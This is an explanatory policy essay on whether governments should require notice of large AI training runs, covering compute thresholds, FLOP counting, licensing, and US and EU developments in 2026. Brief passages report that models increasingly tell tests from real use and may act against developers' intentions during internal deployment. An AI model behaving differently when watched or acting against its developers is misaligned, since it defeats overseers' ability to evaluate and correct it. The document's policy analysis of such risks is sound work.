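# Mandatory government notification of large AI training runs, and whether unpublished reviews earn public trust

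## What training runs, notices and reviews are

A training run is the computation that produces or substantially changes an AI model. The largest runs occupy thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and few companies can pay for them. Some governments have required those companies to report such runs, and others are considering it. A report may lead officials to examine the finished model, and they may choose not to publish their findings. Designers of such a system must decide which runs to cover, what companies must file and when, how officials should check those filings, and how much the public should see.

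The terms are easy to confuse, so this section uses an invented company, Larkfield, as an example. Larkfield is a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains models near the limit of current capability (each law defines that boundary differently). It is about to build a model called Wren.

### How Larkfield makes a model

Wren is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on several hundred billion adjustable numbers called parameters. Before the main run, Larkfield's engineers do small experiments, decide how big Wren will be and how much text it will learn from, and reserve the chips.

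Pretraining comes next. The network takes in a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The training program compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts every parameter slightly to make the correct token more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe this "large pre-training run" as the foundational run, on a large amount of data, that builds the model's general capabilities.

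A pretrained Wren has wide knowledge but is not much use as an assistant, so Larkfield trains it further on examples of good answers and by rewarding it for solving problems in subjects such as programming. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), improvements in capability come more and more from techniques applied after the initial training, including ones that let a finished model use more computing power while it answers. Larger pretraining runs still help too. This complicates any duty to give notice, because a notice filed before pretraining describes a model that may gain some of its strongest abilities months later, and using more computing power to answer involves no training. The European Commission deals with part of the problem by treating everything Larkfield does to Wren from the start of pretraining onwards, including fine-tuning, as part of the life of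 a single model.

Larkfield's staff, and perhaps outside specialists, also test Wren for dangerous abilities and try to defeat its safeguards. In 2025, several companies released models with added safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reliable testing before release has since become harder, partly because models more often distinguish a test from real use. A clean test result is therefore weaker evidence that a model will be safe in real use.

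Meanwhile, Larkfield's own engineers may already be using Wren to write code and run experiments. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) notes that it is very uncertain how much such internal use speeds up further AI development. A law that applies only at release would not cover this period. Developers often release a model in steps, first to chosen partners and then to everyone. They may release it through an app, a paid connection for other software, or a file that anyone can download. Larkfield cannot recall a file once people have downloaded it, though it can switch off an app.

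Larkfield could tell a government something at each of these moments:

| Moment | What Larkfield could report | What nobody knows yet |
|---|---|---|
| Before pretraining, with the chips reserved | Planned size, data and computation | What Wren will be able to do, beyond forecasts |
| During pretraining | Computation used so far, changes of plan | What later training will add |
| After later training | Final computation, first measurements of ability | Whether the safeguards hold |
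| After testing | Results, including any dangerous ability | How Wren behaves outside a test |
| Before wide internal use | Which staff will use Wren, for what, under what controls | The effect on Larkfield's own research |
| Before release | The model itself, for outsiders to examine | What the public will do with it |
| After release | Accidents, misuse, major updates | Harm that no one has yet noticed |

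In practice, the stages can overlap more than the table shows. Larkfield may test Wren throughout, and staff may use early versions before pretraining ends. The general trade-off is still that an early notice gives officials more time but comes before there is a Wren to examine.

### FLOP, and why governments count computation

A government that wants to hear about Wren before Wren exists needs a trigger that Larkfield can work out in advance. The usual choice is the amount of computation. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. A run's total FLOP measures how much computation it used. (Chip makers also quote FLOP per second, which is a speed.)

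For a common type of language model, the European Commission gives this approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the computation in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For each token, running the network forward takes about two operations per parameter, and working backward to find the adjustments takes about four more, which gives the 6. If Wren has 300 billion parameters and learns from 15 trillion tokens, the run needs 6 × (3 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

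Larkfield can calculate the same figure from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed, and the share of that peak they achieve. Suppose it has 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, the figure the Commission uses for one common Nvidia chip. If the chips achieve 40 percent of that peak, together they perform about 7.9 × 10^18 operations per second, and the run takes about 40 days. This method is a useful cross-check because it doesn't depend on knowing Wren's design.

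A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. Wren would cross a threshold of 10^25 FLOP but fall well short of one of 10^26.

The European Commission chose computation because it combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number that companies can estimate fairly easily. Two real models in its guidelines show why size alone is not enough. One has 3.8 billion parameters and took about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train. The other has only 600 million parameters but took more, 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because it was trained on far more text.

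The Commission's general rule is to count all computation that contributes to the model's abilities. If Larkfield uses a model to write 100 practice texts, keeps the best ten for training and never makes them public, it counts the computation used to write all 100. It may leave out safety tests and failed experiments. If Wren learns from a larger "parent" model, a technique called distillation, Larkfield may also leave out the computation used to train the parent. A small model can therefore gain a good deal of ability that its own count does not reflect.

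Computation is a rough guide to capability in other ways too. A company could spend 10^24 FLOP on a model that only transcribes speech. The computation needed to reach a given level of performance has also been falling, as Bommasani and colleagues observe, so the models that fall below a fixed threshold become more capable each year. They call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and advise governments to prepare to replace the measure itself as well as update the figure. That seems right to me as a matter of design, because officials can use a count of operations to decide which models to examine, but not to determine what those models can do.

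### Registration, notification, review and licensing

Larkfield registers as a company by filing its name, its address and the name of the person responsible for answering officials, and it updates the entry when something changes. This gives the government someone to call, but the government doesn't learn from the registration that Wren is under way.

Larkfield notifies the government about a particular run, reporting that it is training, or is about to train, a model above the threshold and supplying the details the law requires. It does not need permission, so the run goes ahead even if officials never reply. Any penalty would be for failing to report the run.

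In a review, officials or evaluators they appoint examine the model, its safeguards or Larkfield itself. Unlike a filing system, this requires access and skilled people. A review can happen without any duty to notify. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department unit that tests AI models, had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes the arrangements with developers as voluntary. A government can also collect notices for years without reviewing anything.

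A review can end in a classification instead of a pass or a fail. Under President Trump's June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model". That label leads to further steps, such as government access for up to 30 days before the developer shares the model with other trusted partners.

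Under licensing, by contrast, the law forbids Larkfield to train or release Wren until the government approves, so the project cannot proceed if officials do nothing. A licensing system normally includes a review, which then becomes a condition of going ahead.

The practical difference between these arrangements is what happens if Larkfield proceeds without an answer or declines to take part. The wording of a law only partly determines this. Section 3(c) of the June order rules out using the order to create a mandatory licence. But the nonprofit Protect Democracy, in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), argues that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products. Both could be true if companies expect trouble for refusing a legally optional review. Establishing whether they are requires evidence about how officials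 treat a company that refuses.

### Five things a government may publish

Suppose officials have reviewed Wren. They could release any of the following:

- that a review took place: officials examined Wren in March;
- the criteria: they asked whether Wren could break into a defended computer network without human help, and fixed in advance how many successes would cause concern;
- the outcome: Wren exceeded that number, and Larkfield agreed to limit access to approved customers;
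- the reasons: the safeguards blocked most attempts at misuse, but officials judged the remaining risk too high for open access;
- the detailed findings: the exact instructions that defeated the safeguards, the records of each attack and the software flaws Wren exploited.

The case for secrecy differs from item to item. Detailed findings could give an attacker instructions, though redacting sensitive passages may make it possible to publish part of them and most of the reasons. The outcome alone would help an attacker much less. Larkfield might still object to releasing it, or even to announcing the review, because either could reveal to competitors that Wren exists.

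Governments and companies do release some of these items without the others. The public could tell from the total of 40 assessments that CAISI was busy, but not which models it had assessed or how they fared. In June 2026, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while it went on evaluating models internally, according to people familiar with the matter cited in the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Under the current American arrangement, neither side has to release results or even confirm that a company took part, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns* explains. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to announce that the company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive", but his announcement did not reveal the outcome.

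The term "unpublished review" is therefore ambiguous unless the reader knows which items are missing. An agency might publish its criteria and announce that Wren met them only after Larkfield added a safeguard, but withhold the test records. Another agency might never acknowledge that it had seen Wren. Both reviews could fairly be called unpublished, but only the first gives outsiders a conclusion to hold Larkfield to. An opinion piece, Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, objects to the absence of several items, including the list of covered companies, the criteria and the logic behind any outcome. Publishing the criteria would answer only one of those objections. The narrower term "unpublished outcome" means a conclusion, and any action that follows, that the government and the developer know but the public does not.

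### The position in December 2026

The United States had a reporting duty under an executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. In the European Union, providers of the most advanced models must now notify the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, and the Commission has been able to enforce the rules with fines since 2 August 2026, according to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The US government reviews models under a voluntary framework and planned to give the details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). In early November it declined to give key documents about the framework to Protect Democracy, which had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing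 Framework*. CAISI has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

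## Whether to require notice before training

The case for making a company such as Larkfield report a training run before it starts took its usual form in 2023. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed that governments set safety standards for the most capable models, require developers to register and report so that regulators can see what is under development, and make sure developers meet the standards. The paper's 24 listed contributors included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though they did not necessarily endorse every claim. A critic can accept some steps of the argument for early reporting and reject others.

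### Why a report at release may come too late

When pretraining starts, nobody can be sure what Wren will be able to do. A model's average error falls fairly smoothly as developers add computation and data, but Anderljung and colleagues point to skills that improved abruptly, including modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. They acknowledge that other researchers dispute these jumps. The argument depends only on the weaker claim that neither Larkfield nor a regulator can rule out a dangerous ability in advance, and users have repeatedly found new abilities in models that were already on sale. For the same reason, officials can learn from a notice that Wren is planned, but not whether it will be dangerous.

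Some harm could occur before any release. Thieves could copy Wren's parameters from Larkfield's computers and run the copy without Larkfield's safeguards. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues argued this mostly from the general history of computer crime. There is now more specific evidence of how exposed developers are. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That count makes theft before release hard to dismiss, although it does not show how many of the issues were serious or that anyone stole a model.

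The other danger is Larkfield's own use of Wren. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers how its models might cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. For the kinds of misbehaviour it covers, Anthropic judges such harm less likely to come from customers' use than from use inside the company. Internal use is also becoming more important. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR, a nonprofit that examined Anthropic's data and interviewed its staff, estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed much of the gain to help from AI. If Anthropic's judgement is right, a release-only law leaves out the riskier period.

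Notice before training gives officials more time to prepare. Suppose Larkfield files a notice 30 days before pretraining, pretraining takes 40 days, and later training and testing take another 90. Officials then have 160 days before release. If they first hear of Wren 30 days before release, they have 130 fewer days to recruit testers with security clearances, build suitable tests and warn the operators of power grids and hospitals. They also lose the chance to inspect Larkfield's defences before there is a model to steal.

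None of this shows that the law must require notice, since Larkfield could notify the government voluntarily. But Lawfare observes that developers have no clear business interest in disclosing some information about their training practices that governments probably need. The companies most willing to report voluntarily are also probably not the ones that officials most need to hear from.

### What Dario Amodei asked for in November 2026

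Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has moved in stages towards government control of training. Anthropic supported state transparency laws in 2025, and in June 2026 Amodei called for binding rules modelled on aviation safety. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from the same month, proposed letting the government block dangerous deployments. The rules would cover models that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending. The published summary calls for developers to release regular risk reports and to give a designated agency details of their security on request. It includes no requirement to announce training runs.

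On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation that would reach training itself. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes the central duty: companies would complete a risk assessment "each time they commence training or internal deployment of a new frontier model". It would cover security, monitoring and alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend. The main proposals would send information to different people:

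| Amodei's proposal | Who would receive information or act on it |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment at the start of training or internal use | The company writes it and independent auditors check it |
| Disclosure of serious incidents involving a model | The public |
| Mandatory testing of frontier models | Government agencies, or testers they license |
| Evaluators with roughly the access of employees | The evaluators, working inside the company |
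| A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps to improve its successors | An agency, which could lengthen the wait |
| Power to block training, internal use or release | The government, through a defined procedure |

Amodei's essay does not propose a duty to tell the government that a run is about to begin. If Larkfield finished its assessment on Monday and began training Wren on Tuesday, it would have met the assessment duty without informing any official. Yet Amodei also wants the government to be able to stop a training run, and officials cannot stop a run they don't know about. Anyone drafting a bill from the essay would have to add a notice requirement or make the evaluators inside the company report the run to the government.

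The assessments are easier to game than a bare notice because they consist largely of judgements, which a company can shade, while a start date and a FLOP total are either roughly right or wrong. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the assessments but doubts that anyone could specify one that Meta or xAI would find difficult to game. According to thezvi, Anthropic itself wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and kept another as its real policy.

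There is also some doubt about how hard Anthropic will push for any of this. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agreed with much of the essay but, according to Common Dreams, complained that Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted only one federal bill. That bill, an industry draft, would have let the government block a dangerous model only when catastrophe was imminent. Amodei has since promised to make legislation on these principles a top priority.

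The essay also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company would extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory. OpenAI's leaders wrote that they had taken a similar step with their next flagship model (Deutscher, 2026, *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts*). Other research at Anthropic continues, so the effect may be small. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that the pause delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, and thinks this is a slight underestimate.

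Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* says nobody outside Anthropic could confirm that the start date moved, because nobody outside saw the original schedule. That may be a little too strong. Anthropic has begun to let in embedded evaluators, who might be able to check, and its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk, had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. Still, a notice would have been useful here. If the law had required Anthropic to file its planned start date in the autumn, an official could now compare it with the new one. The public would be no better informed unless the official published the answer.

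### What notice costs, and whether anyone would use it

Computation is a poor measure of danger, for reasons that concern the choice of threshold. Sara Hooker, who contributed to the 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues, published a critique of compute thresholds the following year. Dean Ball, a policy writer who later helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, opposed a California safety bill in 2024 partly because it regulated models instead of people's conduct. Anderljung and colleagues had already conceded some of this when they proposed a very large amount of computation as an initial way to identify candidates and wanted the scope to reflect other features over time.

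An imprecise threshold is much easier to defend for notice than for licensing. Filing a notice for a harmless model would take Larkfield some staff time, whereas waiting for approval could delay a useful product for months. Under either rule, though, a dangerous model below the threshold would escape the requirement.

Someone can oppose regulating models and still support disclosure, as Ball does. In October 2024 he and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project and is far more worried about catastrophe, proposed that frontier developers tell the public more about their models' capabilities and their safety plans. Someone who takes that view may prefer publication to a confidential filing with the government.

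A filing system creates new copies of developers' secrets. According to thezvi, companies that promised evaluators the same access as employees have since withheld some of it, partly to protect intellectual property. Governments sometimes expose confidential files. California's attorney general required charities to submit lists of their major donors in confidence, and the office then mistakenly posted nearly 2,000 of those lists on its public website. The mistake came out in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), in which the Supreme Court struck down the requirement. An agency that held every frontier developer's training schedule and the location of every large cluster would be an attractive target for spies.

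A thief would mainly want Wren's parameters and Larkfield's training methods, and a notice doesn't have to include either. Anthropic's June proposal for security information suggests a sensible approach, in which the company keeps the details and the agency asks for them when it has a reason. Requiring approval would mean disclosing much more, because officials would have to inspect much of what Larkfield most wants to protect in order to judge whether Wren is safe.

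Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has warned since 2023 that government control over computation would lead to licensing of AI development. His worry is plausible, since Anderljung and colleagues discuss licensing as an option, and within two years Amodei went from supporting transparency laws to requesting a power to block training. A regulator that already has a list of training runs would find it easier to start requiring approval for them.

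American experience so far gives this prediction little support. The federal reporting duty of October 2023 lasted until January 2025 without becoming a licensing requirement. The arrangement that Protect Democracy describes as government control over releases developed in 2026, when there was no federal duty to report training runs, so officials evidently did not need one to gain influence over companies. A legislature can still reduce the risk by stating that a run may begin without a reply from the government and by giving the duty an expiry date, although a later legislature could undo both.

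Thierer and other critics of American regulation also argue that it would handicap US companies while Chinese ones carried on. Amodei puts the American lead at six to 12 months in general, which leaves little room for delay. To protect it, he proposes combining domestic rules with export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, a block on China's remote use of data centres, and better protection for parameters and methods, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). In *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues add that slower American progress would slow Chinese companies too, because they would have weaker models to distil from and less worth stealing. This argument depends on the assumption that Chinese progress relies heavily on American work.

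Most of that dispute concerns deliberate slowing, and a notice need not slow anything unless the law requires a wait between filing and training. If the wait were 60 days and Larkfield's 20,000 chips stood idle throughout, it would cost about $58 million, assuming $2 per chip per hour. Larkfield could avoid most of that cost by filing early and using the chips for other work in the meantime, but only if it settled its plans two months ahead.

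Advocates of a pause have nearly the opposite complaint. Lifland wants the United States to halt AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill that would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities, and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules exist. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, said of Amodei's much stronger package that nothing in it would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. From that viewpoint, a duty merely to report a run is very weak. Lifland's colleagues Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield go further and warn that case-by-case regulation could do harm. They argue that regulators do not know how to establish what a model might do, so companies would continue dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval".

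Their warning applies mainly to approval, because a receipt for a form certifies nothing about Wren. Larkfield might still present the receipt as certification, in advertising or in court. Amodei argues that compliance with AI legislation should not shield a company from liability, and thezvi quotes and endorses this view. Such a rule would at least prevent Larkfield from using the receipt that way in court.

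The most serious weakness in the case for notice is that officials may file the notice and do nothing. The 130 extra days are useful only if someone acts in that time. The American precedent is discouraging. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule for regular reports, but it had not completed the rule when President Trump revoked the underlying order four months later. A statute can require officials to act on each notice, for example by deciding within a set time whether to inspect the developer's security, and can provide the staff to do so. Without these provisions, a legislature would have some reason to doubt that the duty was worth creating.

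Even so, people who want a pause have their own reason to support notice. A government cannot enforce a pause, or credibly promise one to China, unless it knows which runs are under way. Lifland supports Amodei's proposals for assessments, testing and embedded evaluators while arguing for far more, and seems to see no conflict in doing both.

### Whether a president can require notice without Congress

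An American president can instruct federal agencies by executive order, but generally needs a statute to make a private company like Larkfield file notices. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills because neither the Constitution nor an act of Congress allowed it.

President Biden's October 2023 order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industrial production for national defence. Section 705 allows the president to obtain information from companies, by subpoena if necessary, where administering the Act requires it. The Commerce Department has long used this section to survey industries that supply the armed forces. The government can argue that advanced AI has obvious military uses, so knowing who is building it is part of knowing the country's industrial capacity.

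Thierer objected that the order turned a law meant to encourage production into a means of restraining it. Unlike the usual survey, the order required companies, even those without defence contracts, to provide ongoing information, including safety test results. President Trump revoked the order before any court had settled the dispute.

A challenger to a similar order today would probably cite *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), in which the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides questions of vast economic and political significance. That principle is a much greater obstacle to licensing than to notice. Asking Larkfield to file a form is close to what section 705 describes, but it is hard to read a clause about gathering information as a power to forbid a multibillion-dollar model.

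Even a lawful order might not last, because the next president could revoke it, as happened in 2025, and Congress has to renew section 705 periodically. A federal statute would solve both problems, and members of Congress have introduced several bills on frontier AI. State legislatures don't need to rely on presidential power. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, which would let them require their own notices.

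### Free-speech claims

A statute would still have to satisfy the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as suppress it. Developers have begun to invoke this limit. In December 2025, xAI sued to block a California law that requires companies to publish summaries of their training data, claiming among other things that the state was forcing it to speak.

Two federal appeals court decisions suggest how courts might treat a notice requirement. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the court sided with a trade group against a California requirement that online businesses write reports on whether their services might expose children to harmful material. It did so because the state was making companies give opinions on a contested subject, even though the reports would go to officials and not to the public. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), by contrast, the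 court rejected an investment manager's objection to filing a list of its holdings with the financial regulator, the only audience for the filing at issue.

Wren's start date, size and planned computation look much more like a list of holdings. A risk assessment of the kind Amodei proposes would require Larkfield to judge what Wren might do, so it is closer to the California reports. The comparison is imperfect, because a court might give the government more latitude over the danger that a model will help someone attack a power grid than over which speech is suitable for children. A drafter who wants the duty to survive should still put the factual notice and any assessment in separate sections, so that a court could strike down one and leave the other.

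Licensing raises a different and more severe problem. Courts have not settled whether a model's parameters count as speech. If they do, a rule against publishing them without approval would be a prior restraint, the kind of restriction American courts treat with the most suspicion. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), an appeals panel struck down export licensing for encryption source code on this ground, but the full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case and never ruled. This argument has little force against notification, because Larkfield can file its form and start training Wren the same afternoon.

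## Choosing which training runs must be reported

A notification law has to state which training runs it covers, in terms Larkfield can apply while Wren is still being planned. Legislators have mostly chosen compute thresholds. The EU AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP. President Biden's 2023 order used 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The rules for counting compute also matter, because the same project can fall on either side of a threshold depending on which operations the developer includes.

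### Estimating a run before it starts

Researchers usually write the European Commission's formula as C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Suppose a company plans a model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

C = 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is above the European threshold and well below 10^26. A model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would exceed both:

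C = 6 × (1 × 10^12) × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token. In this design, called a mixture of experts, a small routing network sends each token to a few of many parallel blocks. The 6 in the formula is the number of operations per active parameter for each token, so N has to be the number of active parameters. If the trillion-parameter model uses 100 billion parameters per token, its run takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the earlier figure. If the reporting form had a field only for "parameters", companies could report the same run as above or below 10^26 FLOP, so the form should require both the total and active parameter counts.

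The formula also leaves out some computation, such as comparing each token with the others in a long document. A company whose estimate is close to a threshold should check it against its chip-hours.

Much of the case for using computation is that a company can estimate it using only numbers it settles early. *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (Heim, 2024) points out that leading runs often need tens of thousands of chips, so developers plan them carefully and already have good reason to get the total right. Outsiders can check the total too. A cloud company that rents chips to Larkfield can tell how many ran and for how long without seeing Wren's design or data. Heim also thinks the measure is hard to evade, because a developer that uses less computation will generally end up with a weaker model. A developer can much more easily manipulate a benchmark score without changing the model's general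 ability.

Cost keeps most small organisations below the reporting thresholds. A training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million and one of 10^26 FLOP about $140 million, excluding salaries and experiments. These figures assume the same chips and 40 percent efficiency as for Wren, at $2 per chip per hour. A university laboratory is therefore unlikely to cross either threshold by accident.

Heim treats a threshold only as a trigger for closer examination, and calls the link between computation and risk perhaps the most controversial part of the case. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, gives another example of the abrupt gains in ability that Anderljung and colleagues described. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, but performance jumped to well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

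### Deciding which operations count

There is no agreed standard for measuring training computation, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, and published estimates usually cover only the final pretraining run. A law that relied on such estimates would miss a good deal of computation, so it needs its own counting rules. One simple rule is to count arithmetic operations of every kind, so that a developer cannot escape the law by changing its number format. Heim advised the EU to write "operations" instead of "floating-point operations" because training could move to integers.

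**Reinforcement learning.** Suppose Larkfield is also planning a smaller model, Finch, with 90 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. Pretraining takes 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold. Larkfield then uses Finch to generate attempts at programming problems, scores them automatically, and adjusts the parameters to make good attempts more likely. If the attempts come to three trillion tokens, training on them takes about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP and brings the total to 9.7 × 10^24, still below the threshold. But generating the attempts also takes about two operations per parameter per token, which adds 0.5 × 10^24 and brings the total to roughly 1.03 × 10^25, above the threshold.

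The rule should count every step in the loop: writing the attempts, scoring them and learning from them. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, adds reinforcement learning and fine-tuning to a model's total. Under its wording, a company could still argue that writing attempts is using the model, not training it. One more sentence in the definition would prevent that argument.

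**Fine-tuning.** Larkfield should add any further training of its own models to the same running total, including work by an affiliate. Otherwise it could divide one large run into several small ones. It is harder to set a rule for a start-up that downloads and fine-tunes another company's model. The FRONTIER Act's total includes the original run, so a start-up that spent a few thousand dollars fine-tuning a model of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP could arguably have trained a frontier model. Under the more lenient rule in California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, a fine-tuned version of a covered model would have become a new covered model only if the fine-tuning used more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's guidelines use a third of the original model's computation as a rough test, which in this example would be 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

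Either of those last two approaches would work for a notice duty. Officials probably do not need a form from everyone who adapts a downloaded model, but they would want to know about a modification on the scale of a major training run. The form for such a modification should name the model the company started from.

**Learning from another model's outputs.** Training a student model with eight billion parameters on two trillion tokens of Wren's answers would take only about 10^23 FLOP. Generating those answers would take another 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, so counting that work would raise the total more than tenfold but still leave it far below the 10^25 threshold. Counting Wren's own training too would put the student over the threshold, but the same rule would also cover every tiny model trained on a few of Wren's answers.

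No total works well for a model trained mainly on another model's outputs. A better rule would count the generated text and also require a short notice, whatever the total, when the model that generated it is already above the threshold. The developer could report that model's name and the number of generated tokens used, both of which it knows even if a competitor made the model.

**Computation spent when answering.** The computation that a finished model uses to answer questions does not belong in the training total. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* observes that serving a popular model can eventually take far more computation than training it did. If the law counted this computation, Wren would cross one threshold after another as customers kept using it. The exception is computation used to produce text that Larkfield keeps and trains on, because that is part of making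 the next model. For all other computation spent on answers, officials have to rely on tests of ability, and should specify how much computation the model may use on each answer.

An accurate count of computation can still mislead, because better algorithms let developers achieve more with the same amount. The same article cites research estimating that, for language models, these improvements are equivalent to doubling the computing budget every nine months. At that rate, after 30 months a developer could achieve with 10^25 FLOP what had once taken 10^26. If the estimate held, a developer could by April 2026 have matched the models President Biden's order was aimed at with a tenth of the computation set as the order's threshold.

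Officials could multiply each run's operation count by an efficiency factor, giving what is known as effective compute, but Larkfield would then have good reason to dispute the factor. It is simpler to count actual operations and let the regulator lower the threshold. The European Commission can move its threshold in either direction, but under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the responsible official could only raise the American one. The official would have to review it at least every two years and consider advances in algorithms, which are usually a reason to lower it.

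There is a reasonable argument for leaving the reporting threshold unchanged. If the richest companies reach a dangerous ability first, governments and other developers have some time to study it and prepare defences before cheaper models catch up. Heim therefore does not assume that thresholds must change as algorithms improve. But the argument holds only if someone uses that time well, and defences against some dangers may never be good enough to make a widely available model harmless.

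### How many models a threshold would cover

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models would exceed each threshold. They started with the total computation available for AI, which they expected to grow by a factor of about 4.1 a year. To get this figure, they averaged an estimate of 3.4, based on chip supply and AI companies' share of it, with one of 6.3, based on the growth of training computation between 2017 and 2023. They gave the lower estimate three times the weight and acknowledged that this choice was subjective.

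They then assumed that 40 percent of this computation would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to serving users, experiments and other work. They assumed the largest run each year would use between 5 and 50 percent of the training total, and divided that total among models of different sizes following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90 percent went to models that used at least a tenth as much computation as the largest. They then drew models at random until they had used up the computation for each size class, and counted the models above each threshold.

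| Threshold | Released models, April 2025 | Forecast for end of 2028 (median) | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

The April 2025 counts come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks notable models. They are estimates, because leading companies have largely stopped publishing how much computation they use. The forecast is also an imperfect guide to how many models any one law would cover. The database leaves out less prominent models and the method ignores companies that modify existing ones, but the forecast counts some models that are available only where neither European nor American rules would apply.

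More recent evidence raises doubts about the 10^26 line in particular. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took much less, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. This is only one developer, and Kaplan may not have counted FLOP the way a law would. Still, requiring notification only at 10^26 could miss most new models from one of the leading companies. The disclosure also suggests that the forecast for that line may prove too high.

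A threshold of 10^25 looks like the better choice for notice. Even 300 models over several years would mean only a modest number of forms. CAISI had completed a little over 40 assessments by May 2026, so 300 models would be too many to review thoroughly, but a government does not have to review every model it is notified of.

### Thresholds that move with the largest run

A fixed threshold covers more new models each year as ordinary training runs grow. Kumar and Manning therefore also considered a threshold set at one tenth of the largest run so far. Their median forecast is that this rule would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90 percent interval of 6 to 35. An agency could plan its staffing much more easily around a steady number than a rising one.

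Larkfield would have trouble applying such a rule by itself, because it doesn't know how much computation its competitors are using. Officials would have to publish the threshold, perhaps every January, and they could calculate it only if companies had already reported their runs. They might also want to round it, because anyone who saw a threshold of exactly 2.3 × 10^25 could multiply by ten and learn the size of a company's confidential run.

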